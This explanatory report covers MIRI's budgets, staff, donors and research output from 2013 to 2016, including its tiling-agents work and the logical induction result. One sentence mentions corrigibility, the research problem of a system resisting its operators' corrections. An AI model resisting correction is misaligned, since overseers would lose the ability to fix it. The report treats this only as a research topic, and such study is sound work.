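# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's budget, staff and donations, 2013 to 2023

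## What MIRI was and how its money, staff and output are counted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum. It was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, shortly after it sold that name and its annual conference to Singularity University, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Its programme narrowed with the change of name, and in its tax filing for 2014, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute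 Inc*, MIRI described itself as still cutting back outreach and work on AI strategy to put more into technical research.

Most of that research was called agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. One of its plainer problems is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so that reasoner must give the statement "this digit of pi is a 7" a probability of 1 or 0, even for a digit nobody has computed. A person without time to do the computation would sensibly answer one in ten, but the standard theory does not explain why that is a good answer or how it should change as the person computes more. This matters for AI because a program's behaviour is also a mathematical fact, and a system that has to predict another program, or an improved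 version of itself, cannot work all of it out beforehand. In 2018 MIRI recast its agent foundations agenda as different approaches to one unsolved problem, how to characterise good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### The figures

US charities above a modest size file an annual Form 990 with the tax authority that lists their revenue, expenses, assets and pay for senior staff. The financial columns below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of these filings. The 2023 figures also appear in the prior-year column of MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its filing for 2024. ProPublica's data leave out the number of employees. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes the filings in more detail, gives employee numbers for four of the eleven years.

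| Year | Revenue ($M) | Expenses ($M) | Net assets at year end ($M) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | – |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 8 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 13 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | – |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | – |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 26 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | – |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | – |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | – |
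| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 32 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | – |
| Total | 60.4 | 43.6 | | |

MIRI took in about $60.4 million over the period and spent about $43.6 million. 2021 alone accounts for 42% of the revenue, so an average over the whole period does not describe any one year very well.

Outside accountants reviewed MIRI's accounts for 2013 to 2015 and audited them from 2016, when MIRI first raised more than $2 million and came under a California rule requiring an audit. A review is less thorough than an audit because the accountant asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line but does not test the underlying records.

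### Reading the money columns

The expenses column shows what MIRI spent, which could differ widely from what it budgeted. Its fundraising posts usually gave budgets, which are a poor guide to spending in years of fast growth. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI projected spending of about $2.8 million for 2018. Late that year it raised the estimate to around $3.5 million, and by its own count it spent just over $3.75 million, about a third more than the original projection.

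Total expenses also include much besides research. MIRI divides its costs into programmes, management and fundraising. Programmes took 44% of the total in 2014 and 72% in 2018, according to Civic Intelligence. The split rests partly on management's estimates of how staff used their time, so small changes in it mean little. But the change from 2014 to 2018 is too large to ignore, as spending on programmes grew about sixfold while total spending grew a little under fourfold.

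Revenue includes contributions (gifts and grants), interest, dividends, and the profit or loss on assets MIRI sold. Contributions made up $58.5 million of the $60.4 million in revenue over the eleven years, but changes in annual revenue don't always reflect changes in fundraising. Revenue fell by about $0.6 million between 2013 and 2014, while contributions fell only from $1.33 million to $1.24 million. Most of the drop in revenue came from asset sales, which produced a gain of $366,000 in 2013 and a loss of $129,000 in 2014. In 2021, losses on asset sales left revenue slightly below contributions. In 2023, contributions made up less than two thirds of revenue, and investments made up nearly all the rest.

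MIRI's change to accrual accounting in 2014 is another reason for caution about the early years. Until then, MIRI recorded money when it changed hands. Afterwards, it recorded income when it earned it and costs when it incurred them. Income earned before such a switch but received after it can be missed by both methods, so tax rules require an adjustment to include it. MIRI's adjustment was $663,840, spread over four years at $165,960 a year. In its 2014 and 2015 filings, MIRI added each year's instalment directly to net assets, without counting it as revenue, and listed the remainder as a liability. This is why it showed $531,000 of liabilities at the end of 2014 despite having no real debt. The 2014 financial statements counted the three later instalments as revenue, so they showed $1.63 million for the year, compared with $1.13 million on the Form 990. MIRI warned that the switch complicates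 comparisons with earlier years.

Accrual accounting has a larger effect on the later years because of gifts that donors restricted to particular years or purposes. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), MIRI records such a gift as revenue when it recognises the contribution, and holds it under "net assets with donor restrictions" until the stated time has passed or it has done the stated work. It then moves the money to its unrestricted funds without recording new revenue. In 2023 MIRI released $3.49 million from restriction and recorded only $0.92 million in new restricted grants. A large multi-year gift therefore raises revenue in the year it is recorded, even if the donor meant it to cover several years evenly. Part of the money that paid for 2022 and 2023, when revenue was low, had already been recorded in earlier years.

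Because of donor restrictions, net assets also overstate what MIRI was free to spend. According to Civic Intelligence's copy of the accounts, $13.97 million of MIRI's $29.61 million in net assets was restricted at the end of 2021. At the end of 2023, MIRI had net assets of $19.66 million, nearly three years of spending at that year's rate, but it counted only $10.8 million, or about a year and a half of spending, as available for general use within the next twelve months.

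Revenue minus expenses does not equal the change in net assets, mainly because of unrealised investment gains and losses, which are changes in the value of shares and funds that MIRI still held. These go directly into net assets and are not counted as revenue on the Form 990. In 2018 revenue exceeded expenses by $2.05 million, but net assets grew by only $1.26 million because MIRI's investments lost $789,000 on paper. In 2022 the paper loss was $2.43 million. MIRI included that loss in its audited income for the year, which was minus $491,000, while the tax form showed revenue of $1.91 million. Both figures are correct under their own accounting rules. Over the whole period, the items outside revenue roughly cancelled, adding about $2.1 million to net assets.

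MIRI accounted for cryptocurrency differently. It recorded donated coins at their market value on the day of the gift and kept them at that value until it sold them, unless it had to write them down to a lower value. Its accounts therefore didn't show any rise in a coin's price until MIRI sold the coin.

### Why MIRI's own totals differ from its filings

MIRI published its own figures for money raised and spent in annual reviews, and these rarely match its filings to the dollar. For 2018, its own figure for spending was just over $3.75 million, while the figure on its Form 990 was $3.66 million. MIRI gave the renovation of its new Berkeley office as an example of why the figures differ. Its internal count includes the full cost of a renovation in the year the money is spent, while its formal accounts treat the renovation as a fixed asset and spread the cost over its useful life as depreciation.

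The filing allows a rough check of this explanation. According to Civic Intelligence, MIRI's fixed assets rose from $108,000 to $245,000 during 2018, after $82,000 of depreciation, so MIRI must have bought about $220,000 worth of fixed assets that year. Counting depreciation instead of purchases would make the filing's total about $137,000 lower than MIRI's own. That is more than enough to explain the actual gap of about $90,000, and smaller differences presumably offset the rest.

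The 2018 gap is wider for income. MIRI reported raising just over $5.1 million, while the filing lists contributions of $5.52 million. MIRI attributed such differences to how it tracked donations internally. Money owed to MIRI also rose by $681,000 that year, so gifts promised in 2018 and paid in 2019 may explain part of the gap. In earlier years the two sets of figures agreed closely, with a difference of five dollars for 2015.

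Donated office space also causes a harmless discrepancy. MIRI recorded the space as both a gift and a cost in its audited accounts but left it out of the Form 990. This explains the entire $32,530 difference between the two expense totals for 2022. For 2023, the donated space came to about $225,000, slightly more than the $217,000 difference between the totals. The table uses the Form 990 figures throughout.

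### Three ways of counting people

The employee count on a Form 990 is the number of people to whom the charity issued a wage statement for the calendar year, so someone who worked for ten weeks counts the same as someone who worked all year. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for an average of two and a half months each. If all nine were on the payroll, they made up about a third of that year's 26 employees but contributed less than two full-time years of work in total.

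MIRI generally used "staff" to mean the people working there at the time, in research or operations. Operations covered fundraising, the office, accounts and communications, and it grew along with research. In 2016, for example, MIRI hired a development specialist, an office manager and a staff writer.

Research staff is the narrowest count. It covers people doing research or, from 2017, research engineering, and excludes operations staff, interns and outside associates. MIRI's research team began 2015 with three members, Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. During the year MIRI hired four researchers and Soares moved to a non-research role there, so the team ended the year with six, while Civic Intelligence's copy of the 2015 filing lists 13 employees. The filing also lists Soares and his predecessor as executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, among the people MIRI paid that year,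 though neither was on the research team at the end of it.

Early in 2017 MIRI's research count was seven. This included both research fellows, whom MIRI compared to permanent faculty, and assistant fellows, whom it compared to postdoctoral researchers on terms of one or two years. Some of the work MIRI listed as its own was produced by research associates who were not on its staff, such as Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. All three counts also leave out contractors. In 2023 MIRI spent $1.42 million on contract services, compared with $4.12 million on salaries. MIRI's cost per head therefore depends heavily on which headcount is used.

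### Measures of output

Publications are the easiest output to count. MIRI claimed 14 technical papers or reports in its filing for 2014 and 14 papers in its filing for 2015. A count gives a short note the same weight as a major result, and it can put work in the wrong year. For example, one of the better results MIRI wrote up in 2018 dated from 2017. The main problem with counting publications is that MIRI adopted a policy of nondisclosure by default, in steps from 2017, under which it kept results private unless there was a reason to publish them. A fall in the count after that date could mean less research or just less publishing.

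Outside review is a better guide to quality. Conference acceptance is the routine kind, and in 2016 UAI, a leading AI conference, accepted two papers that MIRI counted as its own. The most thorough assessment of the early work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and since renamed Coefficient Giving. In September 2016 it released a review of the organisation and reviews of several recent papers, which MIRI described as generally quite critical. Outside review is independent, but it does not happen every year, and reviewers can assess only the work that MIRI is willing to show.

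MIRI also predicted how much progress it would make in each research area in the coming year, and afterwards rated the result from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The predictions make the ratings somewhat more credible, because MIRI had to publish its misses. But the raters were judging their own institute's work and had no outside standard for what counts as "modest" progress in decision theory. For 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, made both the predictions and the ratings. The ratings covered only published work, and more of that year's research had stayed private than he had expected. MIRI cautioned that the ratings were not intended as a good proxy for its overall progress, and it declined to register predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose. It described the private work only in general terms, calling progress in 2018 "steady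 and significant" but also significantly slower than it would have liked.

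## 2013–2014: a small research group on under $1 million a year

MIRI's spending fell from $1.31 million in 2012 to $0.70 million in 2013, while its revenue rose slightly, from $1.63 million to $1.72 million. By then it no longer paid for two large activities, the Singularity Summit and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The Summit was a public conference on the future of AI that MIRI had run since 2006 and sold at the end of 2012. CFAR, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had operated inside MIRI while getting started in 2012.

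The Summit may account for about half of the $612,000 drop in spending. Its income came mostly from ticket sales, according to the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), and ProPublica lists programme revenue of $295,000 for 2012 and $1,200 for 2013. Assuming the conference roughly broke even, it cost about $295,000, or 48% of the drop. If it made a profit, it would explain less of the drop.

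CFAR's share is harder to estimate, because MIRI found the CFAR-related expenses and donations of 2012 hard to separate from its own. The two organizations had fully separated by 2013, when CFAR filed its own tax return. MIRI's wage bill fell by about $127,000 from 2012 to 2013, a fifth of the total drop. Its operations staff stayed roughly the same size, according to the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), so some of the fall in wages was probably due to people leaving with CFAR.

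Donations made up for the lost ticket income, with contributions rising by $323,000 as programme revenue fell by $294,000. MIRI also recorded gains of over $300,000 on asset sales in both years. It ended 2013 with a surplus of $1.02 million, and its net assets more than doubled to $1.78 million.

### McCaleb, Thiel and SV Gives

The largest gift of 2013 came from Jed McCaleb, a developer of the Ripple payment network, who gave $525,000 in XRP, the network's cryptocurrency. It was the largest single contribution MIRI had ever received, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. In its review of 2017, MIRI put the gift at 33% of its 2013 contributions. That is consistent with the $1.57 million in cash and cryptocurrency it raised from March 2013 to February 2014, a period it used because gifts to its winter fundraiser often arrived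 in February. The gift was 39% of the $1.33 million in contributions on MIRI's Form 990 for calendar 2013.

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist and PayPal co-founder, gave $250,000 in the same fundraising year, so he and McCaleb supplied almost half of the total. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, gave $100,000. Other individuals and their employers' matching schemes gave $690,000. MIRI received no grants and had only begun applying for them in late 2013.

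Thiel had been matching other people's donations since the winter of 2005–2006, when he offered up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In winter 2013, he offered to match each dollar given by mid-January, but to add three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor", Muehlhauser told supporters in a newsletter. A new large donor was someone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. The drive finished three weeks early, Muehlhauser reported in a later newsletter.

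In 2014 the Thiel Foundation provided $100,000 to match winter donations and gave about another $150,000, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). MIRI's reporting periods for the two years both include January and February 2014, so adding together the Thiel figures for each year could count some donations twice. A summer match brought in about $400,000, half of it from the sponsors Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall.

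MIRI had aimed to raise $1.7 million in the year to March 2015 but soon decided to focus on recruiting instead. About $175,000 of the $1.24 million it raised in 2014 came from SV Gives, a one-day fundraiser. About $63,000 of that was prizes and matching funds from donors who would not normally have supported MIRI. This money was more clearly additional than matching funds from a regular donor like Thiel, who might have given anyway.

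SV Gives also raised the 2014 donor count by drawing many small gifts from new donors and from people who had stopped giving. In 2017, its best fundraising year up to then, MIRI had 745 donors, slightly fewer than in 2014. The number of donors is therefore a poor guide to how much money MIRI had.

### The gain of 2013 and the loss of 2014

MIRI's $129,000 loss on asset sales in 2014 almost certainly came from Ripple, a cryptocurrency. According to Civic Intelligence, MIRI received $871,600 that year for securities it had recorded at a cost of $1,000,929. But it reported about $97,000 in gains, interest and dividends on everything except its cryptocurrency, which suggests that its other investments didn't cause the loss.

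The "other securities" listed in the filing fell from $512,000 to $14,000 during 2014. The opening figure is close to the value of McCaleb's gift, so these securities were probably mostly Ripple. McCaleb gave another $105,000 in Ripple that year, which MIRI also sold. These figures suggest that MIRI sold coins recorded at about $600,000 for roughly $435,000.

The $366,000 gain of 2013 is harder to explain. Profit on the Ripple that McCaleb donated can account for only part of it. The price rose sharply soon after his gift, but MIRI had sold only about a quarter of the coins by late March 2014, for about $227,000. That quarter was worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave it, so the profit was about $96,000, and some of it may belong to 2014. Even if MIRI's accountants had recorded the donated coins as costing nothing, the sales could account for no more than $227,000 of the gain.

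At least $139,000 therefore came from something else. It may have been a late payment for the Summit, since in 2013 MIRI still recorded income when the money arrived. Or MIRI may have first recorded part of a gift as a gain. A table of earlier years' gifts in its filing for 2014 lists $1.62 million for 2013, which is $288,000 more than the contributions listed for that year elsewhere. ProPublica's data don't identify the assets sold, so both explanations are guesses.

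### From one researcher to three

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. The others were Muehlhauser, the executive director; his deputy, Louie Helm; and Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, in programme management. A second researcher, Alex Altair, wrote a paper on decision theory in April but had left by December.

In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser defended the ratio of four operations staff to one researcher. He argued that people who could organise events and write grant proposals were easier to find than people who could do the mathematics, so MIRI should hire enough operations staff to keep that work away from its researchers. He had led the organisation since 2011, and he spent much of his time in 2013 fixing payroll, the donor database and similar systems. He also ran the on-site logistics of some workshops himself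 and later thought he should have delegated more.

Fallenstein and Soares joined as research fellows in April 2014, which brought the research staff to three. Both had attended workshops in 2013. Soares had prepared by studying several textbooks from MIRI's online list of recommended courses.

McCaleb's 2013 gift helped make these hires possible and let the research programme grow faster than Muehlhauser had planned, but he judged that its growth in 2014 still fell short of his goals. He blamed this mostly on a lack of staff to start new recruitment projects. A shortage of cash did not hold MIRI back, since it ended 2014 with $1.5 million in unrestricted net assets, more than a year and a half of spending at that year's rate.

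Total spending rose by 35% in 2014, and staff costs made up two thirds of the increase. Some of the rest went on legal fees, which came to $108,000, slightly more than Yudkowsky's salary of $103,000.

### The workshops

With so few researchers of its own, MIRI relied on workshops. It invited mathematicians and computer scientists to spend a week or more on its open problems, starting with a day or two of tutorials. The format came from an experiment in November 2012, when four researchers produced the main result of a paper on probabilistic logic in one week. Through the workshops, MIRI wanted to make progress on the problems, introduce more people to them and find people to hire.

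| Workshop in 2013 | Participants | Length | Main subject or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | 3 weeks | Many problems at once; most progress on probabilistic logic, cooperation between programs and self-modifying systems |
| July | 8 | 1 week | Logical uncertainty and self-reference; one result, in a blog post |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | Same subjects as July |
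| December | 13 | 1 week | Same subjects as July; seven short technical reports |

Thirty-five different researchers took part in the workshops, and 15 of them had doctorates, mostly in mathematics. Only three held a university post of assistant professor or higher. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser considered this a weakness because older researchers would know more of the related results and have more practice writing for peer review. The workshops also led to less independent work than he had hoped.

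MIRI's five workshops in 2013 may have cost roughly $155,000, or 22% of its total spending that year. Its 2013 research review doesn't give their cost, so this estimate assumes $31,000 per workshop, which is about what MIRI spent on conferences, meetings and travel in all of 2014, when it held only one. The true figure could be lower, because the $31,000 also covered other trips and events, or higher, because the April 2013 workshop lasted three weeks.

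### Tiling agents and probabilistic logic

The best-known problem from this period concerns an AI system that designs its own successor and acts only when it can prove that the outcome will be acceptable. To approve a successor that works the same way, it must prove that anything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this if both use the same axioms. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The system could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the last.

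MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and called agents that could approve successors like themselves "tiling agents". Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem and some partial ways around it in a draft paper in June 2013, after heavy revision at the April workshop. The paper took about two months of researcher time. That was a lot for an institute with so few researchers, and MIRI then tried having other writers turn Yudkowsky's notes on the next problem into blog posts.

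The probabilistic logic result concerns a related limit on self-reference. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language capable of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it would then contain a version of "this sentence is false". Paul Christiano, then a MIRI research associate, and his co-authors replaced true and false with probabilities. They proved that a system can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. For example, if it gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.5, it can give probability 1 to the claim that it does so. The proof shows that such a set of probabilities exists but gives no practical way to compute it. MIRI saw the approach as one possible route around the Löbian obstacle.

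Löb's theorem could also be useful. Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They showed that programs able to read each other's code can use the theorem to prove that they will both cooperate.

Muehlhauser judged that in 2013 MIRI had produced about as much public research on what it then called "Friendly AI" as it had from 2000 to 2012. The earlier output consisted of only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He also thought that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than MIRI made in 2013. The most common complaint he heard from the researchers MIRI most wanted to work with was that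 its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

### The research agenda

MIRI counted 10 technical papers and reports for 2013 and 14 for 2014. Seven of the 10 were the short reports from the December workshop, so longer work increased more than the totals suggest. On the other hand, the 2014 figure includes a series of blog posts counted as one report, and the 2013 figure leaves out LaVictoire's paper, although MIRI listed it elsewhere as 2013 research.

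Work on AI strategy shrank as planned. According to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), the 2013 output included four papers written for journals and four book chapters. In 2014 MIRI still published five papers or chapters, 15 shorter analyses and 54 interviews with experts, but it had begun nearly all the interviews by early that year. It gave interviews a lower priority in mid-2014 because it thought they were becoming less useful.

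MIRI's most important document of 2014 was its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It set out in one place the research problems that newcomers had previously had to piece together from papers, talks and blog posts. Separate papers covered some of these problems in detail, including decision theory and "corrigibility", the problem of designing a system that does not resist its operators' corrections. MIRI also published a study guide and started MIRIx, a programme of local groups that met to work on the agenda.

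By March 2015, 14 MIRIx groups were active, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. MIRI also hosted eight visiting researchers in 2014, and three of them, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later joined its staff. LaVictoire joined before them, in March 2015, as MIRI's fourth full-time researcher.

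## 2015–2016: the research team doubles and produces logical induction

LaVictoire was the first of four researchers MIRI hired in 2015. Jessica Taylor followed in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December, according to the review of the year by Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer. The four hires brought the research team from three to six, because Soares left research to replace Muehlhauser as executive director.

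In the summer of 2015, MIRI also turned its research associate role, which had mostly been unpaid, into a paid position for people at other institutions. Seven people did substantial work as associates that year, including Demski, Benson-Tilsen, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and, before he joined the staff, Garrabrant. The full-time count therefore understates how much research MIRI was paying for by the end of the year.

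Workshops remained MIRI's main way of recruiting staff. In the summer of 2015 it hosted six and sponsored a three-week fellows programme. These events led directly to job offers for Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, who accepted but delayed his start.

### Five targets for one fundraiser

Much of this growth depended on the 2015 summer fundraiser. MIRI dropped the matching offers of earlier years and asked its large donors to give directly. Soares (2015) published five fundraising goals instead of one, with a plan for each.

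| Amount raised | What MIRI planned to do with it |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Hire one to three researchers, beyond the three it had and two due that summer |
| $500,000 | Grow to ten researchers over the year and hire one or two type theorists |
| $1.5 million | Employ someone to recruit top mathematicians, and make better job offers |
| $3 million | Improve equipment, host conferences and build up reserves |
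| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser, and passed the second target. Ten researchers became the official goal. By March 2017, about twenty months later, MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows. It had also wanted specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, to build tools for studying programs that reason about themselves. It had hired none by then, and an intern, Jack Gallagher, worked on the project instead.

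Most of the growth came in 2015, when MIRI's spending rose by 74%. Spending rose by only 7% in 2016, when MIRI chose to slow down and settle in the people it had just hired. It added one assistant fellow that year, the data scientist Ryan Carey, in September. Demski also agreed to join after finishing his doctorate. In March 2017 MIRI expected its research team to reach ten within three or four months, and in April it announced two more fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. Herreshoff had co-written the 2013 tiling paper with Yudkowsky.

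Contributions rose 28% in 2015, to $1,584,109, even though Thiel stopped giving and McCaleb did not repeat his earlier gifts. A winter fundraiser brought in $328,148. About a third of the year's total came from three sources: an anonymous donor who made a single gift of $219,000; the Future of Life Institute, which gave $166,943; and Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group with many poker players among its donors, which gave at least $137,000 together with a partner foundation.

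In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran a grants programme for AI safety research with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI's main award was $250,000 over three years for agent foundations. MIRI also administered awards of $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project it housed, and $36,750 for the logician Ramana Kumar. These sums were modest compared with MIRI's donations and were spread over several years.

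### Why MIRI still called itself short of funds

In 2016 MIRI raised $2,285,200, 44% more than the year before. The two largest contributions were a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, an entrepreneur and computational biologist. MIRI (2016) announced Borgeson's gift in its August strategy update, calling it the second largest in its history, after McCaleb's.

The rest of MIRI's support also grew, by roughly a quarter. Without those two items, it raised about $1.49 million in 2016, compared with about $1.20 million in 2015 excluding the anonymous gift and the Future of Life Institute money. The number of donors rose from 491 to 571.

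Even so, MIRI spent the autumn warning that it was short of money. It had replaced its usual summer and winter fundraisers with a single one, from mid-September to the end of October. At the launch, MIRI (2016) set targets of $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million. It had told supporters to expect a hard campaign because a few regular donors were giving less than usual. By its first count, in November, 247 donors had contributed $589,316, about $160,000 below the lowest target. MIRI later revised the total to $595,947.

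In its *Post-fundraiser update* of November 2016, MIRI said it could not tell whether support was falling or many donors were waiting until the end of the year. Its revenue for the year so far was $1.73 million, which it did not expect to cover its 2016 costs, let alone a 2017 budget of $2–2.2 million. It turned out that many donors had probably been waiting. They gave about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when MIRI had run winter fundraisers. Nearly a quarter of the 2016 total arrived after 11 November. By 22 December MIRI had made up the shortfall, but it still described itself as "funding-constrained".

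MIRI gave promising researchers a three-month trial before hiring them, and in November it had more candidates than it could afford to try out. It estimated that each extra $75,000 a year would let it try one more person over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five. It was also reluctant to treat one good month as proof of a steady income, because hiring a researcher meant paying a salary for years.

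In the longer term, MIRI wanted 13 to 17 research staff, a budget of $3–4 million a year and a reserve of two years' spending, or $6–8 million. At the end of 2016 it had $3.1 million in net assets, enough for about 16 months at the rate it expected to spend in 2017. It was short of the money it needed to double in size again, but it was in no danger of closing.

There is also good evidence that a lack of money did not limit MIRI's hiring during 2016. MIRI had budgeted $1.825 million for the year but expected to spend about $1.75 million, because it had hired fewer researchers than planned. It won a $75,000 grant from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for a project with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but cancelled the project when it could not fill the postdoctoral post in time. Its tax filing shows revenue about $0.6 million above expenses. Because MIRI already had the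 grant and Borgeson's gift, a larger autumn fundraiser would mainly have changed what it could do in 2017.

### The problem of unproved statements

The most important result of the period was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that "1+1=2" implies any true claim about a digit of pi, so a reasoner who follows this rule must be as sure of that claim as of 1+1=2, even before computing the digit.

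Applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication doesn't fix the problem, because it gives no guidance about what to believe before the proof, which is when a probability would be useful.

In late 2015 MIRI's researchers split the question into two requirements. First, a good reasoner should respect known relationships between statements. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should sum to at most 1, even if the reasoner cannot run the computation. Second, a good reasoner should learn from patterns it observes. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should guess that 8 and 3 appear equally often, though mathematicians have not proved this. The researchers found an algorithm for each requirement, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Garrabrant then found a single condition that satisfied both requirements.

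### A market in mathematical claims

The method treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and must buy or sell at them. A slow, mechanical process adds proved theorems to a list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

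The traders in this market are computer programs that place orders each day based on the history of prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is still consistent with the list of theorems. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

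Their own example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day. A trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, a date chosen here for illustration, the trader's position develops like this:

| Day | Total paid | Lowest possible value of shares | Worst-case net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $10 | +$5.00 |
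| 100 | $50.00 | $100 | +$50.00 |

Until day 10, the list doesn't rule out that the sentence is false, so the shares might be worthless. From then on, each is worth a dollar. The trader never risks more than $4.50 and gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. A fixed price of 99 cents would also fail, because a cent a day adds up without limit. The price has to approach a dollar fast enough that the trader's total gain stays finite.

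The limit on losses keeps gambling from counting as exploitation. A trader who bought one share a day in an open conjecture could gain without limit if the conjecture were true, but could also lose without limit if it were false.

Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, because some sentences refer to their own price. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true and traders should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market could not settle at any price. With continuous orders, a trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

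This rule also makes it possible to build a logical inductor. For any one trader, an algorithm can find prices at which that trader would not trade. Each day, the full algorithm adds more traders to one combined trader and sets prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this works for any such list of theorems.

The market can also assign high prices to true statements before they appear on the list. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and each run takes longer than the last. Running the program on its thousandth input might take until day one million. A logical inductor will still learn to put a high probability on "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n. If it kept underpricing such claims, a trader could repeatedly buy one, wait for the proof and collect the dollar, making unlimited profit while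 risking only about a dollar. The same argument applies to any pattern that an efficient program can detect. For digits of pi that no efficient program can predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from such a method. They designed theirs so that a computer could run it and nobody could exploit it in practice, which were two of the properties, and then proved that ten more followed. This is the best argument that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning, since they did not have to build in the other ten. Some of the remaining properties are impossible for any method of this kind. No computable method can both stay consistent in the long run and become certain of every general law as it processes more of the law's instances.

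Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time very inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that may be. A logical inductor could assign bad probabilities to the next thousand claims and still meet the criterion. It also doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about.

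### Who produced it and what followed

The five authors were Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor. Three had joined the staff in the last five months of 2015, and Benson-Tilsen was a research associate. Garrabrant came up with the central idea within nine months of arriving. He had it while walking to work, according to a reply in MIRI's online question-and-answer session in October (MIRI 2016).

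The hiring of 2015 soon produced results, and the summer fundraiser helped pay for it. But with less money MIRI might still have had logical induction, perhaps later. It had known Garrabrant since his visit in 2014, and he was already working on logical uncertainty as an associate before MIRI hired him.

Soares said in 2015 that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of five large open problems within five years. A year later, he counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, and maybe three. MIRI said logical induction might be its most significant technical result to date.

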